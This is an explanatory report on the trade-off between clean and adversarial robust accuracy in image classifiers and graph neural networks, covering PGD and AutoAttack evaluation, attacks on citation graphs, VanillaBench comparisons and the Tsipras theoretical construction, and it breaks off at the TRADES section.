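# The Trade-off Between Clean Accuracy and Robust Accuracy in Neural Networks for Images and Graphs

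## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

Neural networks that resist deliberately altered inputs tend to make more mistakes on unaltered ones. This is called the trade-off between clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy, which many papers call standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within a stated limit. Most research on the trade-off concerns networks that recognise images. A smaller number of studies examine networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. Researchers disagree about what causes the trade-off and whether it has to exist.

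### Inputs, labels and permitted changes

A classifier assigns one of $C$ labels to an input $x$. A neural network does this by computing a score for every label and picking the label with the highest score.

This report uses two inputs as running examples. The first is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and labels the image as one of the ten digits. The second is a reinforcement learning paper from Cora, which *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) describes as a graph of 2,708 machine-learning publications in seven topic classes, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. Each paper has a list of 1,433 zeros and ones that record which keywords it contains, and 5,429 citation links connect the papers. The report also refers to CIFAR-10,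 which holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and CiteSeer, a citation graph of 3,327 papers in six classes.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although its correct label is the same. To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a perturbation set $\Delta$, which contains every change the attacker may make to one input. For images the usual choice is

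$$\Delta=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\},$$

where the number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. With $p=\infty$ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may move every pixel at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The common $\ell_\infty$ budget on MNIST is 0.3, which lets a mid-grey pixel of value 0.5 end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, usually gets 4/255.

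The budget has to be small enough that the correct label does not change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the original label no longer applies. Some researchers argue that even much smaller changes sometimes alter the correct label.

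### The two formulas

For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because the second formula takes a minimum over the infinitely many permitted changes, the 7 counts as correct only if none of them makes the network predict another digit.

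The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A digit that the network misreads without an attack counts as an error in both measures. A network with 98.8% clean and 89.3% robust accuracy misreads 1.2% of digits without an attack, and the attacker can make it misread another 9.5%. A defence can therefore lose only so much clean accuracy before its robust accuracy must fall too.

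The second formula is very hard to evaluate. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for these norm-bounded sets even when the network has a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

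The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs full access to the network, and it tries to raise the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For the handwritten 7 it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel brightens.
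3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random points. The image counts as broken if any of the runs succeeds.

In symbols, one round is

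$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big),$$

with $\Pi$ for the projection. Take a pixel of value 0.1 and a budget of 0.3. The attack can brighten it to 0.4, but downward it stops at 0. Step sizes and counts vary from study to study. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST; Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, took 20 steps of a quarter of the budget on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, with three restarts. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of full size $\varepsilon$ and stops. One step is enough against an ordinary network: the one that Mądry and colleagues trained on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

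The same attack is also the main ingredient of the best-known defence. Standard training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on unaltered inputs small. Adversarial training replaces each input by the worst version of it that the attacker could supply:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Training alternates between the attacker's inner maximization and the defender's outer minimization. For each batch of digits, PGD attacks the current network, and the weights then take a training step on the altered digits. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step is in a descent direction for the outer problem when the functions are smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. A 40-step attack adds 40 gradient computations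 to every weight update. Some variants combine the clean and adversarial losses. Durgule, for instance, weighted them equally.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit

When an attack breaks an image, the matter is settled for that image. When it fails, a successful change may still exist that the search did not reach. The share of surviving images is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues' own results for a single adversarially trained MNIST network show the effect:

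| Attack ($\varepsilon=0.3$) | Digits still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. Only the attacker's effort differs.

PGD has weaknesses that extra steps cannot fix. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute them to the fixed step size and the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Every term in the gradient of this loss has a factor of either $1-p_y$ or the probability of a wrong label. If the network is almost certain that the image is a 7, all these factors are close to zero, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero,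 and the attack has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, so a network that is not robust can be made to look robust without changing any of its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss.** It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them at set checkpoints if progress has stalled, going back to the best point so far.
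- **Auto-PGD with a different loss.** This loss divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong score by another difference of scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- **FAB.** It searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- **Square Attack.** It uses no gradients at all, only random changes and the scores that come back.

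AutoAttack needs no tuning, which removes one common source of overstated robustness. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fell only from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%, but that of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to 0%. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks alone would have left 89.48% of the images correctly classified by that defence. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

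Certificates can sometimes provide a lower limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image will make the network misclassify it, and the share of images with such a proof is the lower limit. For one MNIST network trained with certification in mind, proofs cover 93.32% of the test digits, and the network still classifies 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Few networks allow such a narrow range. Croce and colleagues warn that certificates often greatly understate robustness when they played no part in training. For most networks, the best available check is to compare attacks with each other. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) does this by scoring each attack against the smallest successful changes that any of the tested attacks found, though smaller ones may exist.

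### Citation graphs

A classifier for the Cora paper can use its keywords, but also the papers around it. A graph neural network (GNN) combines the two. The simplest widely used kind is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

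Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever a citation links two papers. Adding the identity matrix $I$ makes every paper a neighbour of itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each paper's number of links plus one. $H^{(l)}$ contains one row of numbers per paper, starting with the keyword lists $X$; $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. With two layers the whole network is

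$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

For the reinforcement-learning paper, the first layer adds up the paper's keyword list and those of its neighbours, each with a fixed weight, multiplies the sum by $W^{(0)}$ and sets negative values to zero. It does the same for every other paper in the graph. The second layer repeats the weighted sum with the new numbers and produces seven scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The paper's predicted label therefore depends on papers up to two links away. In general, $k$ rounds of summing bring in neighbours up to $k$ links away, as Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*.

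The weight between papers $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d_u$ and $\tilde d_v$ are their diagonal entries in $\tilde D$. Suppose our paper has three links and each of its neighbours also has three. The paper and its three neighbours then each have weight 0.25 in the sum. If an attacker adds a false citation from our paper to one on genetic algorithms that also had three links, the unrelated paper enters the sum with weight 0.2. The weight of our paper's own keywords drops from 0.25 to 0.2, so the two papers now count equally.

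*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes an attacker who can add or delete edges and switch keywords on or off, with a budget that caps the total number of changes. A direct attack alters the target paper itself, while an influencer attack alters only other papers and affects the target through the network's layers. Influencer attacks have no equivalent for images, because changing one test image does not affect how another is classified.

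An edge in a graph either exists or does not, so PGD cannot change it by 0.01. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution. The attack assigns each possible edge change a probability between 0 and 1, takes gradient steps on these probabilities, and scales them back so that the expected number of changes stays within the budget. It then samples several graphs from the probabilities and keeps the most damaging one.

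Robust accuracy on a graph also comes in two versions. A local attack targets one paper at a time and may choose new changes for each, as with images. In a global attack a single altered graph $\tilde G$ has to work against all test papers together, and the minimum moves outside the average:

$$\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(\tilde G)_i=y_i],$$

where $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce. Global budgets can be more generous than they sound. On Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, 5% of the edges amounts to 798 changes while the average paper has 5.68 links, as Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. An attacker with that allowance can replace the entire neighbourhood of many papers, unless a second, local limit applies to each node.

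For graphs, as for images, measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness, and for years that limit was loose. Researchers mostly tested graph defences with changes computed against an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a separate attack for each of seven popular defences, using full knowledge of how each one works, and the defences' scores on a summary measure of robustness fell by 40% on average.

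### Timing of the attack and visibility of the test nodes

All the attacks on images above are evasion attacks: training is over, the weights are fixed, and the attacker alters the test input. In a poisoning attack the attacker alters the data before training, and the network learns from the altered version. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) uses the same division for GNNs. Poisoning is the harder problem to solve, because the attacker has to foresee what training will do with each change:

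$$\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)\big).$$

In an evasion attack $\theta^*$ comes from the clean graph and stays put.

Training and test data are easy to keep separate with images, but they overlap in the way researchers commonly use the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all on Cora, and test on 1,000 others. In this setting, called transductive, the test papers are in the graph during training with their keywords and links, and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training and join the graph afterwards, just as an image classifier is given new photographs after training. Zügner and colleagues observe that in the transductive setting, an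 attack on a test paper is also an attack on the training data if the model is then trained on the altered graph.

Whether a trade-off appears can depend on whether the setting is transductive or inductive. Gosch and colleagues prove that a transductive model can achieve perfect robustness against evasion by storing the clean graph during training and using it at test time in place of the graph it receives. Its robust accuracy then equals its clean accuracy, which does not fall, even though the model has learned nothing about resisting attacks. Real methods can come close to doing this by accident. When Gosch and colleagues re-examined an earlier form of adversarial training on Cora, they found that most of the gain came from an auxiliary step that gave the test papers provisional labels computed on the clean graph. Storing the graph does not work in the inductive setting, because the new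 nodes are not in the stored graph. A claim that a GNN is robust without losing clean accuracy therefore means little unless the setting is known.

### Two meanings of "trade-off"

The literature uses "trade-off" for two different observations. One is a difference between trained models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares a model trained to minimise the ordinary loss with one trained to minimise the adversarial loss. Given enough training data, the adversarially trained model has lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that on images this difference ranges from 4 to 14 percentage points when the two models share the same architecture.

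Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, use "tradeoff between clean and attacked accuracy" in a different sense. They follow one network through one training run, rather than comparing training methods, and argue that additional epochs, or passes over the training data, improve its clean accuracy but make it more vulnerable. Instead of robust accuracy, their theory uses the distance an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean graph, regardless of the correct label. A network that gives every input the same output would be perfectly robust by this measure, even though it would be useless as a classifier.

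Neither observation implies the other. Clean and robust accuracy could both rise through every epoch of two training runs, and the adversarially trained network could still finish with lower clean accuracy than the other network. Or robust accuracy could peak halfway through a single run and then decline while clean accuracy keeps rising. Stopping early would then recover some of the lost robustness, but it would not remove a difference caused by the training objective.

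## How much clean accuracy robust image classifiers give up

Papers on robust image classifiers usually report a new network's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of a similar network with standard training. If a robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, readers therefore cannot tell whether robust training lowered its clean accuracy by two percentage points or six. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* provides the missing figures by comparing 186 adversarially trained models with networks that had only standard training.

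The 186 models date from 2018 to 2024 and come from four tracks of the RobustBench leaderboard, each with its own images and budget. One track uses CIFAR-100, whose photographs are the same size as those of CIFAR-10 but belong to 100 classes, with a tenth as many training images per class. Bunzel subtracted an ordinary model's clean accuracy from that of each robust model, so a negative number is a loss. The last four columns give the average difference, in percentage points, for four choices of ordinary model.

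| Track | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only | Median ordinary model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −24.3 | −29.5 |
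| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −9.5 | −17.9 |

Every average is negative. A loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 means more than twice as many mistakes, because ordinary networks of matching design misclassify only about 5% of the photographs and the robust ones about 12%. On ImageNet the error rises from roughly 18% to 27%. (On MNIST the loss can be under half a point.)

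The smaller loss of clean accuracy on the $\ell_2$ track fits its smaller budget. An attacker who moves all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$. The $\ell_2$ attacker is limited to a length of 0.5, but can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

The average loss is a poor predictor of the loss for any particular network, because these averages cover a mixed collection. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench includes four failed defences with clean accuracy of 89% to 94% and robust accuracy below 2%. It also includes a small network built for certified robustness, with 44.7% clean and 32.6% robust accuracy.

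### Why the choice of ordinary model changes the answer

Bunzel compared robust models with the best and median ordinary models on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 reaches 99.5%. The gap between a robust model and this one is the accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing the robust model over the best available classifier, but it also includes the effects of other differences between the two networks, such as architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the 105 ordinary entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and some at the low end learned from only one or a few examples per class. The same 30 robust models trail the best entry by 17.9 points and the median entry by 9.5.

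Matching robust and ordinary models by publication year makes little difference. The best ordinary results date from 2020 or earlier on the CIFAR datasets and from 2022 on ImageNet, so most robust models are still compared with the same results.

Matching by architecture comes closer to the cost of adversarial training itself, but even then the answer depends on which ordinary network serves as the baseline. Take the WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained one with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Its loss is:

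- 7.1 points against the best ordinary model;
- 3.6 points against the 96.0% that the architecture's designers published, which is the figure Bunzel uses;
- 2.3 points against the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench itself, which has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The robust network also trained on 20 million synthetic images that the designers' 2016 network did not have. Those images might have improved an ordinary network too, in which case 3.6 points understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The ImageNet baselines have a similar bias. When Bunzel took ordinary networks from the torchvision library, he chose versions trained with the original recipes over improved versions of the same architectures.

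Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of the matches are approximate. Nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for those exact architectures, so he used related ones as proxies. Some proxies are much smaller networks. For example, he matched the WideResNet-70-16, which is common among the strongest robust models, with a WideResNet-40-8 that has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100 this proxy introduced an error. Bunzel reports that the track's most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The track's largest reported loss, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% there. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore too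 large. The 14.0 points from exact matches is safer, although it is based on only ten models.

A few robust models have higher clean accuracy than their matched baseline. Bunzel counts two, one on the $\ell_2$ track with a gain of 0.40 points and one on ImageNet with a gain of 0.39. His figures for the most robust $\ell_2$ model give a third, with a gain of 0.17. Both $\ell_2$ gains are measured against a proxy baseline. Among the nine exact matches on that track, every robust model loses at least 0.84 points.

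### The most robust networks, and whether the gap has moved

The most robust model on each of Bunzel's four tracks comes from *MeanSparse* (2024). The method takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations of its internal features around their mean. This weakens the attacker's changes and lowers clean accuracy only slightly.

Two of the four records no longer stand. By April 2026, RobustBench also showed results from a stronger attack, which replaces the added operation with an approximation when it computes gradients. The attack lowered the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the operation. It lowered the CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the original network's 42.66%. The original networks now lead both lists, with clean accuracies of 93.68% and 75.22%.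 For the same reason, the *MeanSparse* records on the other two tracks are somewhat uncertain.

As of April 2026, neither of these lists had a model newer than 2024, but stronger results exist elsewhere. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate, and trained it on CIFAR images and 50 million synthetic ones. For ImageNet, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. VanillaBench contains none of these models. The table compares them with its most robust entries, using AutoAttack throughout.

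| Track | Most robust in VanillaBench: clean / robust | Loss against best ordinary model | Stronger transformer: clean / robust | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.60% / 75.28% | 5.9 | 95.76% / 74.97% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 95.51% / 87.28% | 4.0 | 97.00% / 86.06% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 75.13% / 44.78% | 21.0 | 82.45% / 44.07% | 13.6 |
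| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 78.80% / 62.12% | 12.2 | 83.9% / 71.0% | 7.1 |

The gap has narrowed on every track, most of all on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet transformer beats the median ordinary entry, which has 82.6%. Wu and colleagues compare their transformers only with other adversarially trained networks, so it is harder to say how much of this progress comes from losing less clean accuracy to robustness. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same synthetic images, would presumably also beat an ordinary WideResNet, in which case the loss within one architecture might have changed very little.

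According to *Rethinking RobustBench*, the synthetic images resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do, and the test images with the closest matches gain the most robustness. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave about as much robustness as training on the full set. If these findings hold, some of the recent progress on CIFAR may not carry over to new photographs.

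Small networks trained without extra data still show the older, larger gap. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered its clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the loss of clean accuracy grew from 8.0 to 8.7 points. Of the seven earlier modules that Gonçalves and colleagues tested with the same training method, five also reduced clean accuracy and two raised it by about half a point. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a training method that improves both accuracies over common forms of adversarial training, but they still describe lost clean accuracy as an obstacle to using such training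 in practice. On ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a Swin-L, another kind of transformer, with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy, barely ahead of the best model in VanillaBench.

Image classifiers sometimes lose clean accuracy without gaining robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a number β sets the weight on robustness. When they raised β from 2 to 6, their smaller transformer's clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Its robust accuracy also fell, from 71.22% to 70.69%, although a higher β is meant to increase it.

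### An earlier comparison of ordinary networks

Some early evidence for a trade-off came from networks without adversarial training. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined whether the rise in ImageNet accuracy since 2012 had made networks easier to attack. They tested 18 well-known models from seven architecture families, from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% clean accuracy) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%).

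Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is of little use for such a comparison, because strong attacks succeed on almost every image. Su and colleagues instead measured how large a change each network could withstand. They drew 1,000 test images, left out those that the network already misclassified, and searched for the attack setting that fooled it with the smallest change. For $\ell_\infty$ they used a repeated version of FGSM, and for $\ell_2$ the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a short change that raises a wrong label's score above the others. The average size of the successful changes, $d$, followed a simple pattern:

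$$d\approx a+b\,\log(\text{clean error}),\qquad b>0.$$

Under this formula, cutting the error from 40% to 20% shrinks the change an attacker needs by the same amount as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Su and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were easier to fool on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so the result did not depend on each network having its own set of test images. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the attack. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) reports the same tendency under several measures of robustness, and cites it as support for a general principle that ties higher accuracy to lower robustness.

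The correlation shows that someone who picked an ImageNet network from those years by accuracy alone would tend to get one that was easier to attack, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. The 18 networks differ in depth, width, building blocks and training recipe, and any of these could affect both accuracy and fragility. Members of one family also behave alike, as Su and colleagues stress, so the sample contains far fewer than 18 independent cases. Within a family the relation can even reverse. As the ResNets grow from 50 to 152 layers, their clean accuracy rises from 75.6% to 77.8%, and their $\ell_\infty$ robustness also improves slightly. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the study does not measure how much such training lowers clean accuracy.

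Among adversarially trained networks, however, the more robust ones tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench*'s $\ell_\infty$ track average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98. On ImageNet the figures are 77.9% and 73.1%, and the other two tracks show the same pattern. Larger networks and more training images can raise both clean and robust accuracy, so a robust network may have higher clean accuracy than other robust networks but lower clean accuracy than a normally trained network with the same architecture.

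## The view that the data force a trade-off

On all four tracks of *VanillaBench*, adversarially trained networks have lower average clean accuracy than ordinary ones. One explanation is that the data make this loss unavoidable. Some patterns in an image may predict its label well but be faint enough for an attacker to reverse within the budget. Relying on these patterns makes a network vulnerable, but ignoring them lowers its clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple distribution in which this conflict is provable.

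### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in their construction is a list of $d+1$ numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

The first feature is strong, agreeing with the label 95% of the time when $p=0.95$. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, a small shift towards the label.

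With $d=900$ and $\eta=0.1$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}=1/30$, so its mean of $0.1y$ is three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.2$, which is $2\eta$. Subtracting $0.2y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign.

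| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | below 1% |

The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label given the true distribution, and here it combines the strong feature with the weak ones. No classifier has higher clean accuracy, however much data it is trained on, but the attack makes the Bayes classifier pick the wrong label almost every time.

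The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$, then robust accuracy is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$.

To prove it, let the attacker subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature and leave $x_1$ alone. The attacked inputs with label $+1$ then have weak features distributed exactly like those of unaltered inputs with label $-1$. Only $x_1$ still distinguishes the two groups. It equals $+1$ with probability $p$ in the attacked group and with probability $1-p$ in the unaltered group. Since $p\ge 0.5$, any set of inputs is at most $p/(1-p)$ times as probable in the attacked group as in the unaltered one. Apply this to the set of inputs that the classifier labels $+1$. That answer is correct for the attacked group and a mistake for the unaltered group, so

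$$\Pr(\text{correct under attack}\mid y=+1)\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Pr(\text{wrong without attack}\mid y=-1).$$

The same inequality holds with the labels exchanged. Averaging the two inequalities shows that robust accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error, and the clean error is at most $\delta$.

With $p=0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound by 19 points. At exactly 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

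Tsipras and colleagues also prove which of these classifiers training finds. Their proof covers a soft-margin support vector machine, which is a linear classifier, on data with slightly stronger weak features ($\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$) and $p\le0.975$. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimizing the adversarial loss sets the weight of every weak feature to zero and gives accuracy $p$ on both measures. Under attack, a weak feature contributes $\eta-\varepsilon$ to the correct side on average, which is negative, so any weight on it increases the adversarial loss. In this setting adversarial training works as intended, and robustness requires the drop in clean accuracy.

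### A check on handwritten digits

To see whether real data behave this way, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The attacker can push this sum in the wrong direction by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A pixel is therefore worth using, roughly, only if its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb E[y\,x_i]|$, is at least $\varepsilon$.

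The trained weights followed this rule. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with very little correlation, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier are 70.05% without an attack and 74.65% with one, which cannot both be right because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

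Tsipras and colleagues then trained a classifier in the ordinary way, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

These results fit the theory well, but they may be due more to the linear classifiers than to the digits. In the same paper, an adversarially trained convolutional network classified all ten digits at the same budget with 98.99% clean and 92.86% robust accuracy, compared with 99.31% clean accuracy after standard training. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training gave slightly higher clean accuracy (99.36%) than standard training. The network can combine pixels into strokes and shapes, which are much harder to erase than a correlation with a single pixel.

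On CIFAR-10, which was harder, clean accuracy was 92.20% after standard training. Adversarial training reduced it to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. When half of each training batch consisted of unaltered photographs, the network trained at 8/255 regained 5.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy.

### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

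Mixing clean and altered images is a crude way to choose a point between the two goals. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a more systematic one, starting from a simple identity. An input counts towards the robust error if the classifier already gets it wrong, or if the classifier gets it right but has its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, within distance $\varepsilon$. No input falls into both groups, so their shares add up:

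$$\underbrace{\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}}_{\text{boundary error}}.$$

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

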